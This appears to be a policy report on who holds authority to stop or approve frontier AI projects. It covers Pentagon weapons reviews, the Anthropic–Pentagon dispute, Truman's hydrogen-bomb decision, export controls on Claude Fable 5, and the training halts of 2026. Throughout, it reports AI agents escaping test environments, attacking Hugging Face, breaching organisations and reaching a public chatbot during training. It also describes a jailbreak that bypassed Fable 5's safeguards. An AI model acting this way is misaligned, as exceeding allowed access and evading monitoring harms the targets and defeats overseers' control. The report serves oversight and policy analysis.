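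An AI officer's job is easier than a range safety officer's in one respect, because a company can usually resume a stopped training run from a saved copy, whereas a destroyed rocket is lost. The AI officer can therefore tolerate many more false alarms.

The range is the hardest feature to copy because an AI company usually owns the project and controls where it runs. The nearest equivalent might be a cloud provider that owns the computers but isn't a large investor in the developer. Otherwise, the officer could work for the oversight board, with a direct line to the staff who can cut off the machines.

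### The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons

The Pentagon already has a formal go or no-go review for one type of risky AI project, weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on. Senior officials carry out the review under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current version of a directive that dates from 2012.

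Three people must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second most senior military officer. Before the forces can use it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. The two who review it twice can compare the finished weapon with what was originally promised. The vice chairman is the only serving officer among the four approvers.

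The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) considers a significant loophole. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and its expected duration. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, recommend that the Pentagon also report when it extends a waiver, so that a temporary exception can't last for years unnoticed.

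It isn't clear how much the review has decided. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* treats the fact that nobody had even tried to go through the review as a sign of how demanding it was. But designers can avoid the review by having a person approve each target. As with the four projects that reached the P3CO reviewers, a small number of reviews doesn't show whether the rule is deterring dangerous work or missing it.

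At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Joni Ernst, the subcommittee's chairman, asked whether the directive was keeping up with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops drones and other uncrewed weapons. The Pentagon wanted to raise the group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief. He cited the lessons of that year's war with Iran and a planned interceptor in space that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch. He had a point, since a person can hardly approve each shot at that speed.

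Trump's June memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, in a letter that a rapid update could limit testing. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions without replacing them. The House's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 would allow a year for the update. It would also require procedures to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating each use of force, which comes close to naming who holds stop authority.

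Even a perfect version of the directive would not cover most of what AI companies do. It applies to weapons, so it would not have covered OpenAI's July tests, and software that only recommends targets to a person generally does not have to go through the senior review. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that AI tools had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". A person who has only a few seconds to look at a target may approve it without really evaluating it.

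### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has also asked senior officers to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In July 2025 a U.S. Senate bill (2025) proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The defence act for fiscal 2026 created it as the AI Futures Steering Committee.

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs share the chair. The other members include the second-in-command of each armed service, the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance, and Stanley's office. According to U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must:

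- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that now exist
- forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, and what America's adversaries might do with them
- study how advanced AI would affect commanders, including whether people could override it
- propose safeguards that keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical".

The committee represents the military services that would use the systems. The law doesn't name as members the policy chief, who signs both weapons reviews, or the Pentagon's director of operational testing, although Hegseth may add other members. The law also doesn't define AGI, so the members will have to decide what they are preparing for. They advise on policy and cannot approve or stop a project.

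The law required the committee to be set up by 1 April 2026, to meet at least every three months, and to send Congress a report, with a public version, by 31 January 2027. The committee ends that December. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of it by 30 June, though the Pentagon doesn't have to announce that it has been set up. They point out that the committee has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before the report is due.

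Outside pressure on the committee has mostly concerned China. In March Senator Jim Banks asked for a briefing on the committee and wanted it to study Chinese security practices and how someone might sabotage frontier models, according to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026). Those are sensible questions for military officers, but the committee should also ask what the Pentagon would do if an American model escaped from an American company, which is closer to what happened in July.

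### Three people in ten posts

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is meant to make sure that the department's AI is reliable and that people can control it. GAO, the congressional watchdog, reported on 14 October 2026 that the division had filled only three of its 10 posts as of February. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete as of April.

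A council meant to coordinate this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation, but the department agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and write a charter. GAO had found in an earlier report that the Pentagon was still working out its offices' responsibilities for AI.

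The services also run their own tests, so three people don't test all of the military's AI. But the Pentagon's general AI platform had more than 1.2 million users by May, and Pentagon staff had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents on it. Three people are too few to coordinate safe practice at that scale.

Hegseth's priorities help explain the gap. In January he announced a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive any requirement not set by law, and said the department would treat obstacles in testing and contracting as operational risks, according to the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). He also redefined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. According to a strategy memo from the same month, the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

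In September he applied the same idea to weapons that shoot down drones. His memo requires officials who reject a request to send a signed explanation to a central task force, and it requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of use (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). This is reasonable for a weapon that protects soldiers from an ongoing attack, since delay can kill people and the technology is fairly well understood. The same approach to an AI system that might escape would put the burden of proof back on the people urging caution, as NASA did before the Challenger launch.

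Michael now oversees much of this. His is one of the three approvals an autonomous weapon needs before development, and the barrier-removal team is in his office. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026) that Stanley's office, which includes the Responsible AI Division, now also reports to him. He sits on the steering committee by law and has helped lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force since October. He said the consolidation had reduced duplication, and it probably has, but it has also made him a customer, a reviewer and the superior of other reviewers.

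### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over who may limit the military's use of Anthropic's AI. Anthropic wanted its contract to bar the military from using the AI in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. When Anthropic refused, Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using its model Claude, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. That label is meant to guard against sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

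Anthropic sued, but in April a federal court refused to lift the label, according to a news report cited in a July letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

According to Michael, Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management, directing interceptions and developing weapons, a longer list than the two limits Anthropic emphasised. He also said the company had questioned whether the military used its software properly in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In his view, this made Anthropic an unreliable partner, and he pointed out that Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

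Commanders need to know that a supplier won't switch off a tool during an operation. But limiting use to what is "lawful" gives less protection than it seems to. As Warren's office points out in its letter, the Pentagon regularly buys huge commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information, and an AI could search them on a scale that nobody had in mind when the laws were written. Common Cause (2026) argues that Congress should fix such gaps, rather than leaving them to contract negotiations. That is right in principle, but until Congress acts, a contract may be the only limit.

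The Pentagon could have declined to buy from Anthropic without labeling it a security risk. Using the label in a dispute over terms recalls the 1954 hearing, when officials used a security process against an adviser whose views had become inconvenient. The government wasn't united. According to news reports in May, the White House exempted the NSA's contract from the label. The new contract reportedly dropped the "any lawful use" wording and restricted the use of Anthropic's tools on Americans' data. If so, an intelligence agency accepted a limit much like one that Hegseth had refused.

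Trump's June memorandum then sided with the Pentagon on the larger question of companies' control over military AI. It requires that no company be able to disable an AI system that the forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz note that the memorandum makes the chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for how the military uses AI.

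Suppose a model already in military use sometimes works around its instructions. Its developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, will probably find out first and understand the problem best, but it isn't allowed to shut the model down or make a major repair without permission. Somebody in the government therefore needs to have the authority to stop the model and a duty to answer the developer's warning within hours. That person shouldn't be the commander who is relying on the model that day.

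### Paul Nakasone and other retired officers on boards

A retired officer on an AI company's board no longer has military authority, but may still judge its AI as a military customer would. Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, ran the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, from 2018 until early 2024. He joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and sits on its Safety and Security Committee.

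Few directors could understand the attack on Hugging Face as well as Nakasone, who spent years defending networks and breaking into them. He has also run large secret organisations and knows what foreign intelligence services can do. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA secrets in 2013, called Nakasone's appointment a betrayal of the public because he feared it would bring OpenAI closer to government surveillance. A year after Nakasone joined, OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. There is no evidence that he arranged it, but one of the people judging OpenAI's safety used to lead part of the Pentagon, which is now a customer.

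Theranos, a company that claimed to run hundreds of medical tests on a drop of blood, shows the risk of relying on eminent military officers for oversight. James Mattis, a retired Marine general who had wanted to try the company's device in the field while still in command, joined its board in 2013. The board also included a retired admiral and two former secretaries of state. The technology did not work, and a jury convicted the founder of fraud in 2022. These directors were disciplined and experienced, but they lacked the expertise to check the tests and had no independent source of information about them.

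Senior people in the Defense Department have different worries about AI. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said in 2026 that troops had to be very careful about bringing AI into the use of lethal force, and that people must be confident it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". An AI that ignores its instructions is useless to a commander, so the military has its own strong reason to want AI it can control. By contrast, MeriTalk reported that in September Stanley, who came to his post from the private sector, rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament".

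Each man may be right about the part he is responsible for. An officer who has to use a weapon is directly harmed when it fails. An official who is worried about China may accept a riskier training run, because the first escape would harm a company in another city, or its customers. The military's interest in control is therefore a better safeguard in the field than during development.

A company can get the benefits of an officer on its board without most of the conflict of interest if the officer gives up paid work for defence customers and stays out of votes on whether to release a model the military has asked for. At least one other member needs to be able to check the technical evidence. An officer with stop authority needs stricter terms. A serving officer's next promotion should not depend on a command that is waiting for the model. A retired officer should agree not to work for the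 developer or its military customers for a couple of years after leaving the role.

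## When a government makes the decision

A government sometimes has to decide whether a whole country should build something dangerous, while a company's board decides only about that company's projects. The best-documented case is the American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, because the government has since released most of the secret advice that President Truman received.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

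In September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Edward Teller and some influential members of Congress wanted to respond by building the "Super", a weapon in which an atomic bomb would set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build it.

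The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, met for two days at the end of October. It thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, within five years. A Super could be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and adding more deuterium, which was cheap, would make it more powerful still. But only a full test would show whether a design worked.

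All eight members present opposed the all-out effort. The same report asked for more bomb material and for atomic weapons for battlefield use, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general. Glenn Seaborg, the ninth member, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he disliked the idea of the Super but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

The eight disagreed about what to promise, so they attached two annexes. Six of them wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon, which they said might become "a weapon of genocide". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing", but they wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

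The five atomic energy commissioners then split three to two over what to do, although they accepted the same technical facts. Their memorandum, the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), lists the premises they shared. The Soviet Union could probably build the weapon about as fast as the United States. By 1956 the Super might not let American forces destroy a much larger area than they could by making more atomic bombs. It might even leave the United States more exposed, because a ship could carry a bomb too large for any aircraft into an American harbour.

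| Adviser | Recommendation | Answer to the risk of a Soviet Super |
|---|---|---|
| Six committee members | Never build it | American work would not deter the Soviet Union, and atomic bombs could answer an attack |
| Fermi and Rabi | Do not start, and invite a joint pledge | Instruments could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge |
| Commissioners Lilienthal, Pike and Smyth | Do not build it "at this time" | Smyth doubted that the weapon would help even if the Soviet Union had it |
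| Commissioners Dean and Strauss | Approach Moscow secretly, then build it if that fails and the military agrees | Dean feared giving the Soviet Union a monopoly |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | Find out whether it can be built | A Soviet monopoly would be intolerable |

Henry Smyth argued that Truman could reverse a refusal more easily than an order to go ahead at full speed, and this applies to most decisions of this kind. Smyth admitted that he had no special competence in predicting world events, so he asked for an early review of the decision.

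### Truman's order

The Joint Chiefs, who headed the armed forces, made their case for the hydrogen bomb in papers of November 1949 and January 1950. They thought it might deter a war and would be useful in fighting one, and that other countries might take a refusal to build it as weakness. They saw no sense in calling one weapon more immoral than another. At that stage they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, and did not ask for a crash programme.

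Truman had asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defence Louis Johnson and Atomic Energy Commission chairman David Lilienthal to advise him jointly. Johnson and Lilienthal disagreed so strongly that the three met only twice. In January Johnson sent the Chiefs' latest paper straight to Truman, who told an aide that it made a lot of sense. So Truman was already leaning towards approval before his three advisers had reported.

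On 31 January 1950 the three men signed a recommendation to go ahead, although Lilienthal still had grave doubts, and took it to Truman. The meeting lasted about seven minutes, and Truman cut Lilienthal short when he began to explain his objections. By one official's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when told they could, said there was no choice.

Truman's order told the commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible and left the decision on production until later. The advisory committee had already explained that nobody could establish feasibility without building and testing a bomb, so the order authorised most of what the committee had opposed, although it looked like a sensible approval of one stage at a time. Within days, the public learned that Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying. On 10 March Truman approved preparations for production,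 more than two years before anyone tested a hydrogen bomb.

Truman also ordered a review of the country's aims in peace and war. Lilienthal had wanted that review before the decision.

### Would the Soviet Union have built it anyway?

The Soviet Union would almost certainly have pursued a hydrogen bomb even if the United States had held back. Soviet physicists were working seriously on fusion weapons by 1948. Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The six committee members who hoped the United States could lead by example were therefore probably mistaken.

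But "they will build it anyway" was a good reason to build the Super only if a Soviet monopoly on the weapon would leave the United States much worse off. The six had accepted that a Soviet Super was possible, but they disputed that a monopoly would do so much harm, since American atomic bombs could already destroy Soviet cities. Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build the weapon, and on that his advisers mostly agreed.

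The first American test of a full hydrogen bomb took place on 1 November 1952, 33 months after Truman's order. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion, and in November 1955 it tested a true hydrogen bomb. By a rough estimate, if the United States had waited for the 1953 Soviet test before starting, and had still taken 33 months, it would have had its own hydrogen bomb in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union. In the meantime, the United States would have had well over a thousand atomic bombs.

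Herbert York, a physicist who directed one of the two American laboratories that designed hydrogen bombs, reached a similar conclusion. His article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) judged the committee's opposition basically correct. But York had hindsight, and Truman did not know that a Soviet lead would have been short. American designers also needed a new idea in 1951 to make the weapon work, and a later programme might not have produced it on schedule. Dean's worry about frightened allies was reasonable too.

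Acheson's main objection to restraint was that setting an example cannot persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm. This is a strong objection to the six members' unconditional promise but a much weaker one to the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, which relied on detecting a test and so did not require trust. The Soviet Union could still have secretly prepared a weapon and stopped just short of testing it, but the United States could have continued its own theoretical work as insurance. Truman could have tried this plan for a year at little risk, and if Moscow had refused, he would have had a better case for going ahead.

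### Presidential Directive NSC-25

The commissioners normally decided on new weapons themselves, after consulting the military. They left the decision on the Super to Truman because they thought its consequences were too large for them to judge. Later presidents made it a rule that such decisions go to the president.

In July 1962 an American nuclear test high above the Pacific created a belt of radiation that damaged several satellites. The following April President Kennedy signed *National Security Action Memorandum No. 235* (1963). It required agency heads to tell the president's science adviser about large experiments that might harm the environment, early enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel them.

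Presidential Directive NSC-25 replaced the memorandum on 14 December 1977, under President Carter. It reserves approval of these experiments for high officials, so the agency that wants to run one cannot approve it alone. That agency must explain why the experiment matters and what harm it might do. The rule also applies when people at home or abroad are likely to allege major harm, even if the agency is confident that they are wrong. This is useful because an agency can't avoid review just by being convinced that its experiment is safe.

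The directive also covered launches of nuclear material into space. In 1997 the White House science adviser used this part of it to approve the launch of Cassini, a probe to Saturn that carried about 33 kilograms of plutonium. President Trump replaced the launch rules in August 2019. As SpaceNews reported, the new memorandum requires presidential authorisation only for certain federal missions. It sorts launches into three tiers:

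- The head of the sponsoring agency approves a launch that carries a limited amount of radioactive material.
- The agency head also approves a launch in the middle tier, but only after an interagency board has reviewed the safety analysis.
- The president, or an official acting for him, decides if there is at least a one in a million chance of exposing a member of the public to more than 25 rem, roughly the dose at which doctors can detect changes in the blood. Reactors that use highly enriched uranium go to the president as well.

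NSC-25 could cover some AI projects, but not the ones that have caused trouble so far. It applies to federal agencies, and OpenAI is a private company. It also concerns harm to the physical or biological environment, and stealing code from Hugging Face caused no such harm. The directive would fit better if a government laboratory wanted to let an AI system design pathogens, or to test an agent that might get into a power station's controls.

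A president could write a similar directive for federal AI projects without waiting for Congress. The tiers would be worth copying, but nobody can calculate the chance of an AI escape the way engineers estimate a radiation dose, so a threshold like one in a million wouldn't work. The directive could instead base the tiers on facts an official can check, such as whether the team has switched off the model's safeguards and whether the model can reach an outside network. Extending the rule to private companies would need a law.

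### Export controls and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the American government used an existing law against a model made by Anthropic, a private company. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

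At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national anywhere in the world could have access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) points out that the requirement covered the company's own foreign employees. That evening Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

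The export controls caused the suspension of Fable 5, but Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

| Date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order that sets up voluntary cooperation on new frontier models |
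| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 14 June | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's foreign staff, from the rule on Mythos 5 |
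| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users |

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic tested other models and reported that several weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit. It then trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often.

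Lutnick's letter gave a different kind of reason. It mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* also reported that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. These accounts are compatible, because a letter can name a legal category of danger without giving evidence that it applies.

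A senior official blamed the export controls on how Anthropic reacted to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Relations were already poor after the Pentagon dispute, so outsiders had some reason to wonder about the government's motive. A person close to Anthropic said that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, the government reversed its judgement within three days of the launch.

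The order's legal basis was shaky. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), lawyers at Mayer Brown note that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The Mayer Brown lawyers still thought the fear about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do.

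The episode shows that the state can get a widely used model withdrawn within hours, which could matter a lot in an emergency. But the order only restricted who could use the model and did not address whether the model would obey anyone. An American employee could have kept training it or running it with its safeguards off. Banning foreign staff might even have made an escape harder to contain, if they included the people who understood the monitoring.

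Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The June order met few of those conditions. Lutnick could have included a written summary of the evidence and a renewable expiry date in the same emergency order with very little extra time.

The government also influenced OpenAI's next release, without a formal order. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman said extensive testing was not a bad idea, but he disliked "the government picking the customers". An informal request can be quick and flexible, but it leaves no order for a court to review, and a company may not feel free to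 refuse when a competitor has just lost its best product.

### The White House Accord

Three months later the government chose a much lighter approach. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

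- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways"
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the company's board of directors that receives reports from the other layers and makes sure problems are fixed.

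The promise covers training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped. The wording about hacking was presumably a response to that summer's incidents. But Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the Accord creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor or standard way of testing. The companies will meet to develop standards, and the text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

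No official approves or refuses anything under the Accord. OpenAI had internal safety staff and a board committee in July, and neither prevented the attack. The most useful addition is probably the outside check on whether the controls work, since the monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on those tests.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal work on AI. The other members named that day were Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

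Trump gave the group two aims, keeping America in the lead and protecting the interests of Americans. Its membership makes the first easier to pursue. Clayton's intelligence agencies and Michael's department both want to use advanced AI, while Ferguson's agency is the only one of the four that mainly protects consumers. Clayton has run a financial regulator and a prosecutor's office, so he has experience making companies follow rules, but he has no background in technology and will depend on others to tell him whether a model is under control.

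Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar*. He argued that falling behind would increase known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries, and that being first would help the country deal with them. Trump similarly argues that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage.

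### The case for racing and the case for slowing down

Clayton has a point about defence. If a rival's AI can find weaknesses in American computers, it helps to have a better AI that finds and repairs them sooner. The leading country also has more influence over standards, and it can slow down later without immediately losing its lead. But a lead only helps safety if the country is willing to give up some of it.

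The comparison with the hydrogen bomb in 1949 is weaker than it looks. The bomb was dangerous mainly because a government might use it, so having one could deter a rival from using another. Owning a powerful AI does not deter a rival's AI, or one's own, from escaping. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to an American company, so a longer lead over China would not have stopped them.

People who want to slow down argue that safety methods need more time and that hurrying makes accidents more likely. They also have to explain what a rival would do with that time. To see how the two risks trade off, suppose that only the first country to build the AI can cause a catastrophe, and that slowing down halves the danger from a country's own project. Let h be the harm done if a rival builds it first and keeps it under control, as a fraction of the harm done by a catastrophe.

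| Policy | Chance of being first | Catastrophe risk if first | Catastrophe risk if the rival is first | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 80% | 4% | 6% | 4.4% + 0.2h |
| Slow down alone | 50% | 2% | 6% | 4.0% + 0.5h |
| Both slow down | 80% | 2% | 3% | 2.2% + 0.2h |

The total in the first row is (0.8 × 4%) + 0.2 × (6% + h). Racing does better than slowing down alone if h is greater than about 1.3 per cent, because 0.3h then exceeds the 0.4 percentage points of extra accident risk. Someone who thinks a rival's lead would be a disaster in itself should therefore want to race, but not someone who thinks it would be an ordinary commercial and military setback. Slowing down together is better than racing for any value of h.

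These percentages are invented, and different ones would change the threshold. The example is useful because it lists what an official has to estimate. Clayton's remark covers the harm of being second, but not how much extra accident risk the country should accept to avoid it.

A joint slowdown is harder to verify than the Fermi–Rabi pledge would have been. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and leaves radioactive debris, while a training run looks much like other work in a data centre. Governments could still start with something easier, such as telling each other promptly when an AI escapes, which would not make either country fall behind in AI development.

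### Powers in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has the clearest written power over a frontier model. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask its developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

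This is close to the lawful process that Anthropic asked for, but it depends on a model being sold in Europe. The Act generally leaves out research and testing before a model goes on sale. But developers of the most powerful models must assess risks over the model's whole life, so the Commission can learn something about training once a model is on the market. The Commission would have had little power over OpenAI's unreleased research prototype.

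Britain's AI Security Institute has much deeper technical knowledge than most governments but no power to block a model. It tests models under agreements with the companies and tells them what it finds. For example, it helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. One advantage of this arrangement is that a company may show more to an adviser than to a regulator that could punish it. But the company can ignore the advice or stop giving access.

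In China, a company that offers generative AI to the public has to pass a security assessment and register its model if the service could influence public opinion, as most chatbots could. Much of the assessment concerns political and other prohibited content. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can have a service taken offline. The rules do not apply to research or internal use that the public cannot access. Official guidance from 2025 discusses AI escaping human control, but it is not an approval procedure.

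Nobody outside the Chinese system can say with confidence whether officials also review large training runs in private. The state has many informal ways to influence a company, so the lack of a published rule is weak evidence that no review takes place, and equally weak evidence that China would never slow down.

| Government | What it can do | Could it have stopped tests like OpenAI's in July? |
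|---|---|---|
| United States, export controls | Require a licence before foreigners get access | Only indirectly, if it had named the models beforehand and foreign staff were essential |
| United States, the Accord | Rely on the companies' promises | No |
| European Union | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model on its market | Probably not for an unreleased prototype |
| United Kingdom | Test models and advise, by agreement | No |
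| China | Refuse or shut down a public service | Not under its published rules, though officials might intervene informally |

These powers mostly concern a model's users or its release. A government would need a power over training and testing to cover the July tests. That power could apply in a short list of cases, such as switching off safeguards on a model that its developer rates as highly capable of hacking. The official who decides should not work for an agency that is waiting to use the model. Truman heard from both sides in 1950, but the Joint Chiefs' paper went directly to him, while Lilienthal got a few minutes at the end. A law could require the official to read the written case against going ahead and answer it in writing before approving anything.

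## Stopping a project and deciding when to restart it

No government had clear power to halt a training run in 2026, so training stopped only when the company decided to stop it. OpenAI stopped training more than once that year, and had to work out how to do it while the problems were still happening.

### What a halt needs

A company that wants to stop a project quickly and restart it sensibly needs to settle five things beforehand:

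- A trigger, which is an event that staff can recognise without a long argument, such as an agent reaching the internet.
- A person with stop authority, who can halt the work at once without the project leader's consent.
- A technical means of stopping the work that doesn't depend on the AI or its software cooperating.
- A stated scope, so that everyone knows which models and jobs have to stop.
- Conditions for restarting, and someone other than the project leader to decide whether the team has met them.

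On 27 June, OpenAI had an alert but no clear rule requiring on-call staff to stop the run. By September it had such a rule, but the automatic switch failed.

The scope of a halt is hard to set because a narrow one can leave similar agents running elsewhere, while a very wide one stops the safety research needed to fix the problem. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output for research jobs that could run code or use online tools. It then let jobs resume one at a time as they met new security standards, and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

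### The halts of 2026

Most of what outsiders know about these halts comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the earliest halt in the table, which involved a model that worked on its own for long periods. Anthropic announced its halt on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned his company's delay in September. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report about GPT-6.1 Astra.

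| Company and date | Trigger | Who decided | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming | Only the company's word? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | A long-running model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed | OpenAI | Staff access to the model | Unclear | New tests, monitoring of whole runs, more control for users | Yes |
| OpenAI, from July | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use online tools | Varied, with many still stopped on 18 August | Each job had to meet new security standards | Yes, though METR confirmed the attack |
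| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The attack and signs of Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Yes |
| OpenAI, August | The same | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs about behaviour and safeguards | Yes |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Probably the breaches during tests | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Unclear | Yes |
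| Meta, disclosed by 15 September | Safety and security concerns | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An agent in training reached a public chatbot | Staff stopped one run, and OpenAI then widened the halt | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | The gap closed, and more attempts to break the system | Yes |
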